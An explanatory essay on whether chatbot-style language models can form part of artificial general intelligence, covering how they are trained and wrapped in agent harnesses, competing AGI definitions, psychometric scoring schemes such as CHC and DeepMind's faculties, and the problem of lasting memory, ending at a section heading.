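# Can a chatbot-style language model be part of artificial general intelligence, and what would it still lack?

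## What a chatbot-style model is, and the three claims to keep apart

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained mainly to predict the next small piece of a text from everything before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Several companies that sell LLMs also say they intend to build AGI, but people have long disagreed about how much LLMs have to do with AGI. Many researchers take the middle position that LLMs have some of the abilities that make up general intelligence but will not become generally intelligent through further growth alone.

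That position contains more than one claim, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Distinguishing the claims requires some knowledge of how a model is made and what software surrounds it in use.

### How developers make the model

A chatbot-style model is trained on text, including web pages, books and program code, and nowadays on images and sound as well. A small program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a fixed mathematical procedure with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next.

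Training adjusts the parameters. Suppose a text runs "The capital of France is Paris", and the model, given the first five words, assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.25. The training program scores this as an error of −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. A probability of 0.5 would have meant an error of 0.69, and a probability of 1 no error. The program then works out, for each parameter, which direction of change would reduce the error, and moves the parameter a tiny step that way. For a text of n tokens, the quantity to bring down is

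L = −[ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Truth and usefulness appear nowhere in the formula. Grammar, facts and arithmetic nevertheless help prediction, since a model that can do a sum will put a higher probability on the correct last line of a worked example than a model that can't.

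The result is a foundation model, a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. It is not yet good at conversation. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because questions in its training text often come in lists. Developers therefore train it further on conversations, using example requests with good replies that people have written or selected. Usually, people or another model also compare pairs of replies, and training makes the better one more likely. A chatbot-style model is an LLM that has had this further training to answer users in conversation. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) set exercises in which students build a small chatbot in roughly this order.

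Leading developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a maths problem with a known solution, and a checking program finds that four reach the right answer. In one common scheme, each attempt's weight is its own score minus the group's average score, so a correct attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. Training then makes the token choices in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all sixteen succeed or all sixteen fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This method doesn't require anyone to write out the right reasoning, but it does require a checker, which is easy to supply for a computer program with tests and hard to supply for a wedding speech.

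### How a reply comes out

When a user sends a message, the software combines it with the earlier conversation and standing instructions from the company into one sequence of tokens. The model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, often partly at random, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. A 300-word answer takes about 400 runs.

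Many current models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, and the user may see only some of these steps or none. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), users cannot turn this off in Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The models generate both the steps and the answer one token at a time.

The model's parameters stay fixed throughout a conversation. A chatbot can refer back to something from ten minutes ago because the software feeds the transcript in again with each new message. TecAdmin puts the limit on this input at about a million tokens for the newest models. Van Duijn and colleagues title one part of their book "LLMs are Memory-less Functions".

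### The model, the product and the agent

People use "ChatGPT" or "Claude" to mean at least three things. The model is the set of parameters with its recipe. The product is what a company sells, including an interface, standing instructions and safety filters. An agent, in the broad textbook sense, is anything that takes in information about an environment and acts on it. Van Duijn and colleagues use a narrower sense, in which an agent also uses feedback from its actions to adapt how it acts. They summarize the engineering as "agentic LLM = LLM + harness". The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and calls it repeatedly.

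Consider an everyday request: "Get me two tickets for a concert in town this Saturday, under $80 altogether."

The bare model can only return text. It might explain how people usually buy tickets, or name a plausible band at a plausible hall, but it has no listings to use. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, but its training data end on 18 May of that year, according to TecAdmin, so its parameters contain no information about a concert that a venue announced in October.

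A chat product does better with the same model. It runs a web search and adds the results, today's date and the user's city to the model's input. The model can then list real concerts with prices, but the user still has to buy the tickets.

In an agent, the harness gives the model a browser and a means of payment. The model outputs a short command to search a ticket site, and the harness carries it out, adds the resulting page to the sequence and calls the model again. Suppose the first choice comes to $86 with fees. With that figure now in the text, the model outputs a command to try a different concert. The loop runs until the harness has a confirmation to show. If the tickets turn out to be for the wrong Saturday, the fault may lie in the model's prediction, in the date the product inserted or in the way the harness read the page.

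Ordinary people already have agents of this sort on their devices. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) describes Muse, an agent from Meta that books event tickets and tracks expenses from a smartwatch, and OpenAI's "dots", always-on assistants that can work on several of a user's computers. One model can also sit inside several products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that GPT-6.2 Astra is available in ChatGPT Work, in the programming tool Codex and directly to developers. Two products can also use the same model and differ only in what is built around it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards around Fable.

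It is not obvious whether a test of intelligence should measure the bare model or the whole system. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour testing the whole system. They point out that companies often do not disclose its inner workings, that its parts may be hard to separate, and that a score for the bare model would not represent what people actually use. They admit that this awkwardly makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Some published scores are already for a model and a harness together. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% on a test of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The model got that score with a harness that carries its reasoning over from one request to the next, so it can reuse earlier work.

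### What these systems can do in late 2026

Current models do extremely well on tests and less well at real work. Between mid-October and mid-November, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released new leading models, and Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark tests, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic claims that its new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites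 a press account of METR's results, which says that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned jobs halfway, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, though OpenAI believes some of them did not have improvements made in the last days before launch. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, credits Astra with very high intelligence but "very low wisdom", since it can solve extremely hard problems and still miss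 what the user wanted. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap is general. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends suggest.

### Where the term AGI comes from

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, as Burnell and colleagues recount. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in essentially any kind of operation. In 2001 Shane Legg, who is one of Burnell's co-authors and did not know of Gubrud's paper, suggested the same phrase to Ben Goertzel as a book title. The book's definition included requirements missing from Gubrud's, such as a reasonable degree of self-understanding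 and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when it was created.

The phrase caught on because some researchers were frustrated with their field. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that around 2000 these researchers thought their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines while perfecting single-task systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone who worked on anything narrower.

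Definitions of AGI have multiplied since. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A proposal by thirty-three researchers defines it as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. The first definition is about the work a system does and the second is about the range of its abilities, so a system could meet either one without meeting the other.

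Whether current systems count as AGI depends heavily on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that they already are AGI, because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition. The claim met definitions based on task performance but failed those based on a profile of abilities or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions, for lack of evidence that the systems replace workers. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The individual verdicts may therefore be out of date, but the answer would still depend on the definition even if all of them changed.

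### Three claims

With these terms in hand, the middle position separates into the following.

(A) An LLM has some of the abilities that make up general intelligence.

(B) An LLM can be a component of an AGI. A component is a part of a larger system with an identifiable function that helps explain what the system can do.

(C) LLMs are a path to AGI, meaning that developing them further leads to it.

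Claim A, that an LLM has part of general intelligence, does not imply claim B, that it can be a part of a generally intelligent system. Claim A concerns the model by itself, while B also depends on the system around it. A translator who turns Finnish into superb English but needs a whole day for each sentence has an ability that live interpreting requires, yet she is too slow to do the job. An LLM could likewise reason well in text but be too slow or too unreliable for the rest of a general system to work with. Or the system might get the same ability from another part and not need the LLM.

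C does not follow from B either. A light petrol engine was a necessary component of the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane, but a workshop that only made engines lighter and stronger would not have produced an aeroplane. The wings and steering came from separate work, much of it on gliders without engines. Similarly, an LLM might supply language and general knowledge to an AGI whose lasting memory came from a different line of research. B would then be true, but C, at least in its plain form, would be false.

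The plain form matters because "developing further" can be read narrowly or widely. Read narrowly, it means larger models, more data and more of the kinds of training described above. Read widely, it covers anything a company might add to an LLM, including parts that nobody has invented yet, which would make C true of almost any AGI that had an LLM among its predecessors. The middle position denies C on the narrow reading. Some people who accept C have little use for B, because they expect the model itself to become the whole AGI rather than a part of one.

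The claims also require different kinds of evidence. C is a forecast. Evaluating B requires explaining what the LLM would do in a larger system and what would happen if engineers removed it. A is the easiest to test now, since anyone with access to a model can give it tasks, but the results count for or against A only if we have a list of the abilities that make up general intelligence.

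## How general intelligence is divided into abilities, and how the abilities are added up

Most lists of the abilities that make up general intelligence come from psychologists, who derived them from people's scores on mental tests and still disagree about what explains those scores.

### One factor, a hierarchy, or a rate of learning

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, including tests that look quite different. He proposed that a single ability, general intelligence or g, contributes to performance on all of them. Later researchers found the same positive correlations, called the "positive manifold", in many populations and with many sets of tests.

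Statisticians measure the strength of this pattern by the share of variation that the first principal component captures. This component is the weighted total of the test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. For k tests that all correlate with each other at r, its share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. Five tests that all correlate at 0.4 give (1 + 1.6)/5, or 52%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual share in people at 40 to 60%. He adds that g predicts education, job performance and health, and that values of g from independent teams' sets of tests correlate above 0.95.

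All this could be true even if g doesn't measure any single thing in the brain. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations would also appear if each test drew on a sample of many small processes, because any two tests would then share some processes. Another theory is that abilities help one another grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. Krakauer therefore distinguishes g as a statistical regularity, for which the evidence is very strong, from g as a cause, which remains in dispute.

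Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC) keeps g but places broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, below it and dozens of narrow skills below those. Raymond Cattell had distinguished fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallized knowledge, which they have already acquired. In 1993 John Carroll surveyed the existing statistical studies of test scores and arranged the results into the three-level hierarchy. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme. The evidence for it, as for g, is that certain scores reliably correlate. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) points out that CHC describes this grouping without explaining it.

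François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC puzzles, objected in 2019 to measuring intelligence by test performance. He argued that a developer can make a system skilled at a known task with enough training data, and that this skill implies nothing about general reasoning. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge and the amount of practice it had. Suppose two chess programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same rating, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent. His definition is a proposal about what to measure, so human test scores don't support it the way they support g or CHC. The closest ability in CHC is fluid reasoning. The definition is also hard to apply to commercial models, because companies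 rarely disclose all of a model's training data.

### Whether models' scores rise and fall together

Language models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, which is evidence against the common leaderboard assumption that each benchmark measures a separate ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) calls that assumption naive. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports average correlations between tests of 0.56 in an earlier analysis of 29 models and 0.73 in a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Krakauer's figure is 90%, well above the usual human figure, for 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science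 and programming.

This has more ordinary possible explanations than a shared general ability. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so release dates alone would produce correlations. When Krakauer subtracts the trend over time, the share falls from 90% to 77%, which is still high. But this doesn't remove the effects of model size or overlapping training text, and companies also work to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

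Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening. It explains 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models that write out long reasoning arrived. The later group contains only four models, which he accepts is too few to confirm a change. When he removes the general component, seven of the ten correlations between his five benchmarks turn negative, which he reads as specialization that the general factor had masked. The average correlation of −0.24 is weak evidence for this, because removing the first component from five equally correlated tests leaves every pair at exactly −0.25, whatever the tests measure. The pairs that stay positively correlated are more informative, notably competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59) and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

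Ilić and Gignac concluded that benchmark results show achievement, which is similar to crystallized knowledge, and give little evidence of fluid intelligence. Haznitrama and colleagues found a result that supports this when they gave ten models Raven's matrices, a standard test of fluid reasoning that involves working out the missing figure in a grid. Scores on the picture version had almost no correlation with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks (0.09), but correlated strongly with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of Chollet's puzzles (0.87). The second correlation is based on six models, so it is suggestive at best.

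Models' scores can also show a strong common factor even when every model lacks some ability. Factor analysis uses the differences between models, so an ability on which every model in the sample scores zero has no effect on the result. Finding such gaps requires a list of abilities drawn up in advance.

### Ten domains at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the proposal by thirty-three researchers mentioned earlier, takes such a list from CHC. It uses a well-educated adult as the standard for AGI. Its signatories include Kevin McGrew, a leading CHC theorist, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. Each of the ten domains is worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% counts as AGI.

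The tests are adaptations of those that psychologists give to people. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, with examples, instead of issuing a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Passing a particular dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient. Since companies sometimes train on material very close to a test, evaluators should also reword the questions or use similar ones. The scheme leaves out bodily skills such as movement and touch. Out of ten points per domain, the results were:

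| Domain | Example task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
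| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Choose quickly between 5.11 and 5.9 as the larger number | 3 | 3 |
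| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The profile is good evidence for claim A, that an LLM has some of the abilities that make up general intelligence. GPT-5 gets full marks in two domains and nearly full marks in a third. It scores zero for memory storage because, like GPT-4, it did not keep what it learned from one session to the next. It scores no higher than GPT-4 on speed, partly because it handles images and sound slowly. These scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, so they don't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

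GPT-5 gets 29 of its 57 points from three domains: knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. It gets 28 out of 70 points, or 40%, in the other seven. A different but equally reasonable list of domains could therefore give the same model a noticeably different total. Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are one choice among many.

A model's score can also depend on how the tester adapts a human test. On-the-spot reasoning includes one point for adaptation, which Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The test-taker sorts cards by a hidden rule, is told only "right" or "wrong", and must notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 got zero for adaptation. But when Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5, a set of tests with their own version of card sorting, the models did best on card sorting, and several reached the human range.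 Aguilera Briones says the CHC list is hard to rig because its domains were set before anyone tested an AI, and a developer can't quietly drop an inconvenient one. He also notes that evaluators choose how to adapt the tests and set the weights, and he asks them to disclose those choices.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also list ten abilities, but they draw on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as test scores. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

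Both lists have ten entries, but they overlap only in part. Mathematics counts for a tenth of the total in the Hendrycks scheme, whereas mathematical knowledge is one of many entries under memory in DeepMind's list. Speed counts for another tenth in the Hendrycks scheme. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of DeepMind's ten because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and they want evaluators to measure it separately. Attention, metacognition and social cognition are full faculties in DeepMind's list but appear in the Hendrycks scheme only in part or under different headings.

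The two schemes differ more in how they compare AI with people. Burnell and colleagues want a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education to take the same tests as the AI, under the same conditions and with the same tools. The AI's score on each faculty is the percentage of the sample that it beats. If it beat 70% of people at reasoning and 20% at learning, its profile would show both numbers. In the Hendrycks scheme, 100% represents a person who has mastered every tested area, which most graduates have not.

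Burnell and colleagues don't add up the percentiles. A system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties would have a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real work. One above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each faculty. They also describe a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, but warn that no practical sample captures everything people can do.

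The published profiles describe imaginary systems. To profile real ones, researchers need private tests that models haven't seen in training, and for several faculties good tests didn't exist. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, they named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the widest gaps in testing, and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. The framework sets out what evidence would count for or against an AI having a given ability, but so far it includes no scores for GPT-5 or any other model.

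### When one ability stands in for another

A total is compensatory if strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A person with a poor memory can compensate by keeping a notebook. AI developers do something similar when they give a model a whole archive with each request so that it doesn't have to remember the contents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and fail for work that builds up over days or weeks, and that a search engine can correct a model's unreliable recall of facts but can't give it a memory of its own experience. Whether a substitute is good enough depends on the task. A long input may work as well as memory for an hour's work on one document.

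A formula for the total fixes, for all tasks at once, how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones. With the arithmetic mean, a point gained in one ability fully offsets a point lost in another. GPT-5's scores of 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 add up to 57 out of 100, so their arithmetic mean is 57%. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so the single zero makes it zero. If GPT-5 scored 1 instead of 0 for memory storage, the arithmetic mean would rise to 58%. The product would become 7,257,600, whose tenth root is about 4.9, so the geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 49%.

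Neither result is believable. Under the arithmetic mean, going from 0 to 1 in an ability adds as much as going from 9 to 10 in general knowledge. A system could also score 90% with no memory storage at all, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would have a kind of amnesia despite its high total. They recommend reporting the score for each ability along with the total. Under the geometric mean, GPT-5's perfect mathematics score adds nothing while its memory storage score is 0, and raising that score to 1 would look like covering half the distance to AGI.

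Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing. He uses a family of averages that contains both:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores and p sets how much compensation to allow. At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. For a system with just two scores, 9 and 1, these four settings give 5, 3, 1.8 and 1. Fourati's coherence score is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1:

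C = ½ ∫ Mₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

Under Fourati's scoring, which penalizes imbalance between abilities, GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. He starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues. He penalizes imbalance because abilities depend on one another. In people, reasoning needs working memory and learning needs durable storage, and in engineered systems the weakest part often limits the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point when they compare a mind to an engine whose defective parts limit its power, though this comparison fits poorly with their own method of adding up the scores.

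However, the 24% depends heavily on Fourati's choices. GPT-5 scores practically nothing at p = −0.5 and p = −1, so nearly all of its 24% comes from the positive half of the range. Averaging only from 0 to 1 would almost double it. The formula also breaks when p is negative and a score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. He then reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but using one thousandth would have given about 31%. To support the 24%, he notes that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. But percentages on two different tests have no common unit, and their closeness may be a coincidence.

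A strict average is also sensitive to how finely someone divides the abilities, because more subdivisions mean more chances of a zero. When Fourati applies a geometric mean inside each domain, GPT-5's auditory processing score falls from 60% to almost zero, since the model scored zero on rhythm, musical judgment and distinguishing speech sounds. By that rule, a person who transcribes speech perfectly but can't keep a beat would also score close to zero on auditory processing.

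The short forum post *Broadly human level, cognitively complete AGI* separates the question of whether an AI has reached a broadly human level from the question of whether it has all the human faculties in proportion. The post accepts current LLMs as AGI in the plain sense of the words but denies that they meet either condition. An arithmetic mean partly reflects level, and the lowest score partly reflects completeness. People want one number for both, but no average can measure both, which is a good reason to publish all ten scores.

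### Abilities that hold each other up

Reynolds thinks the scores are incomplete because general intelligence consists of the abilities together with whatever keeps them working when conditions change. He borrows the idea of a homeostatic property cluster from the philosophy of science. This is a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Biological species are the usual example. Their members share many traits because they share ancestry and interbreed, though the boundaries are fuzzy and individuals vary. On this view, a single round of testing, with every ability weighted equally, would miss the mechanisms that hold the abilities together.

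Instead of weighting all abilities equally, Reynolds would give more weight to those central to intelligence, judged by how strongly they correlate with g in people and whether other abilities depend on them. In his example, reasoning gets 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and speed 6%. Memory storage gets only 7%, down from 10%, although he argues at length that a system without lasting memory is missing something essential. A plausible weighting can thus easily work against its author's purpose. Reynolds calls the weights illustrative and open to revision. Applied to GPT-5's scores, they raise its total from 57% to about 64%.

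His case for repeated testing is better. He proposes three measures of stability:

- Does the pattern of strengths and weaknesses survive when testers reword questions, take away tools or come back later?
- Does the system keep what someone taught it after one day, three days and a week?
- Do its errors decline over several attempts with feedback?

To calculate the second measure, testers divide each later score by the score just after teaching. A system that scored 80% just after teaching, then 60%, 40% and 20%, kept 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 of what it learned, an average of 0.5. Reynolds combines the three measures with a geometric mean, so results of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 give about 0.545.

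He also worries that a model might score 70% on reasoning one day and 30% the next. That is unlikely if the model's parameters haven't changed, because a fresh session would repeat the previous day's performance, apart from random variation in the answers. Retesting after a delay is much more informative about what the system learned after its training.

Reynolds would also remove tools to distinguish compensation from contortion. He imagines two systems that both score 80% at retrieving facts. One uses a database and still scores 65% when testers disconnect it. The other reads the facts from a very long input and scores 20% when testers remove that input and try again a day later. The database is compensation because it extends an ability the first system already has, while the long input is contortion because it replaces an ability the second system lacks. The scores are invented, but an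 evaluator could run this test on any commercial system whose tools can be switched off.

### Whether human categories suit machines

All of these schemes measure machines against categories that researchers developed for people. A model might have abilities that people have no name for, or it might get a human-like score that means something quite different than it would for a person.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) describe an "ascription fallacy", which is concluding from a machine's human-level results that it works as people do. Their example is Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues found that other language models came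 close to Centaur's fit on one standard experiment without this training, using only retrieved information about the task. Matching human behaviour was therefore weak evidence that a model uses the same processes as people.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further, claiming that a general factor in language models has nothing in common with human g. It presents this as a theorem, but the formula only lists four possible influences on the factor, such as correlations in the training data, and listing them doesn't rule out a shared cause. The paper also emphasizes that eight models got perfect scores on a 50-question knowledge test, and calculates that this would almost never happen by chance. But nobody thinks the models were guessing. The test was probably too easy to tell them apart, which would be a flaw in the test,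 not in CHC.

Haznitrama and colleagues provide better evidence for a mismatch. In their spatial memory test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. People struggled most to remember which boxes they had opened, and scored about 98% when given a full written record of their moves. Models always had this record, because they would otherwise have had no information to work from, yet several scored near zero on the harder picture version. Low scores on the same test therefore reflected forgetting in people but a failure to use available information in models. Across the three tests, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did better and worse under the same conditions as people. The other eight models showed either no such pattern or the reverse. Only eleven people took the spatial memory test, so the human figures are rough.

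Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any concrete standard has to start with humans, because they are the only existing example of general intelligence. They admit that their list isn't exhaustive and that their examples lean towards English speakers. Burnell and colleagues concede more, expecting some human faculties to prove irrelevant to machines, and machines to have abilities that people lack, such as taking in text directly without seeing or touching it. They leave the human division between short-term and long-term memory out of their list because it may reflect how brains happen to store things. Their framework also covers only what a system can do, not how it does it.

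That deals with the ascription fallacy, since a claim about performance needs no claim about mechanism. A model that solves equations has mathematical ability in the sense that claim A requires, even if its method is nothing like a human's. But limiting the claim to performance doesn't deal with the results on spatial memory. A psychologist can infer a good deal from one person's test score because results from thousands of earlier test-takers show which abilities tend to occur together. For a model with a different pattern of failures, the same score may predict little beyond performance on that test. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks.

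## Lasting memory, learning after training, and knowing what one does not know

Correcting a chatbot usually improves its answers only until the conversation ends, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage in one assessment. Some researchers consider this a minor engineering problem, while others think it proves that language models are the wrong kind of machine for general intelligence.

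### Why developers freeze the parameters

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, has founded a company called Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They want to build AI that keeps learning while people use it, so they have a commercial interest in pointing out the shortcomings of AI that doesn't. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, Javed distinguishes a model's parameters, or weights, from its state. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, but the state changes with the text in the context window, which is the stretch of input the model can process at once. Once a fact drops out of the window, the model behaves as if it had never been given it.

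A developer could run the training procedure again after every correction, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a network learned before. It can happen even in a model with only two parameters. Suppose a model predicts café bills as a × (coffees) + b × (cakes). It has learned that a coffee costs $3, so a = 3, and it has not been trained on cakes, so b = 0. Then a bill for one coffee and one cake comes to $7, and the model's prediction is $4 too low. Training moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the error. The effects of a and b are equal for this bill, so each rises by 2 and training stops at a = 5 and b = 2. The model now gets the new bill right but predicts $5 for a coffee. Training on the old and new bills together would have given a = 3 and b = 4, which fits both.

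Most of a language model's billions of parameters contribute to many unrelated outputs, so updating the model on one example at a time does a lot of damage to those outputs. Developers limit the damage by updating on large, mixed batches. Javed's example is Cursor, a programming tool whose maker collects data from many users and then updates its autocomplete model on all of it together. This works for what the users have in common, but it doesn't help someone who wants to teach her own copy something particular, because she supplies only a single stream of examples.

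### One correction in four places

Suppose a shop owner uses an assistant to plan deliveries, and it proposes 8 a.m. for her Leeds branch. She replies that deliveries there must never come before ten, because the street has a school on it and is closed to vans in the mornings.

While her message is in the context window, the model has her exact words, her reason and the plan she objected to. It can move the delivery and also identify the same problem with a 9:30 collection. In a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel describes a similar experience writing essays with a model. The first few paragraphs it suggested were bad, but after he rewrote one and showed it the result, the next suggestion was good. By the next session, the model had lost all of that context. Some context can be lost sooner, because certain products compress a long conversation into a summary to save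 space. Patel found that the programming assistant Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary had left out the reason for it.

The assistant might instead save a note, such as "Leeds: no deliveries before 10", and insert it into every later conversation. The note leaves out the reason for the rule, so in August, when the school is closed and the street is open, the assistant can't tell from it that an earlier delivery might be possible.

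A third option, called retrieval-augmented generation, is to keep the whole conversation in a database and search it for each new request. This preserves the owner's full wording, but the wording affects the plan only if the search finds it, and a request to "sort out Thursday's vans" may not resemble a message about a school. If the council later reopens the street, the database will contain both the old rule and the new one. Park (2026), in *Position*, a paper on memory and AGI, points out that such a store doesn't reorganize its contents, and that outdated entries are hard to find and remove. Even if the search returns both messages, the model might follow the wrong one. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a benchmark called Belief-R, on which many models failed to update their conclusions reliably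 given new information.

Finally, the developer could train the correction into the weights. The model would then not need to look it up, and the correction might improve its plans for other streets near schools. But the weights would hold no record of who made the correction or when, so it would be hard to withdraw. If customers share the model, they would all get the change, along with any damage the training did to the model's other knowledge. The model may also learn the fact in only one direction. Park cites experiments in which models trained on "A is B" often failed to produce "B is A". The assistant might correctly state when vans can reach the Leeds branch and still fail to name the branch that vans can't reach before ten.

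### The argument that a frozen model cannot be generally intelligent

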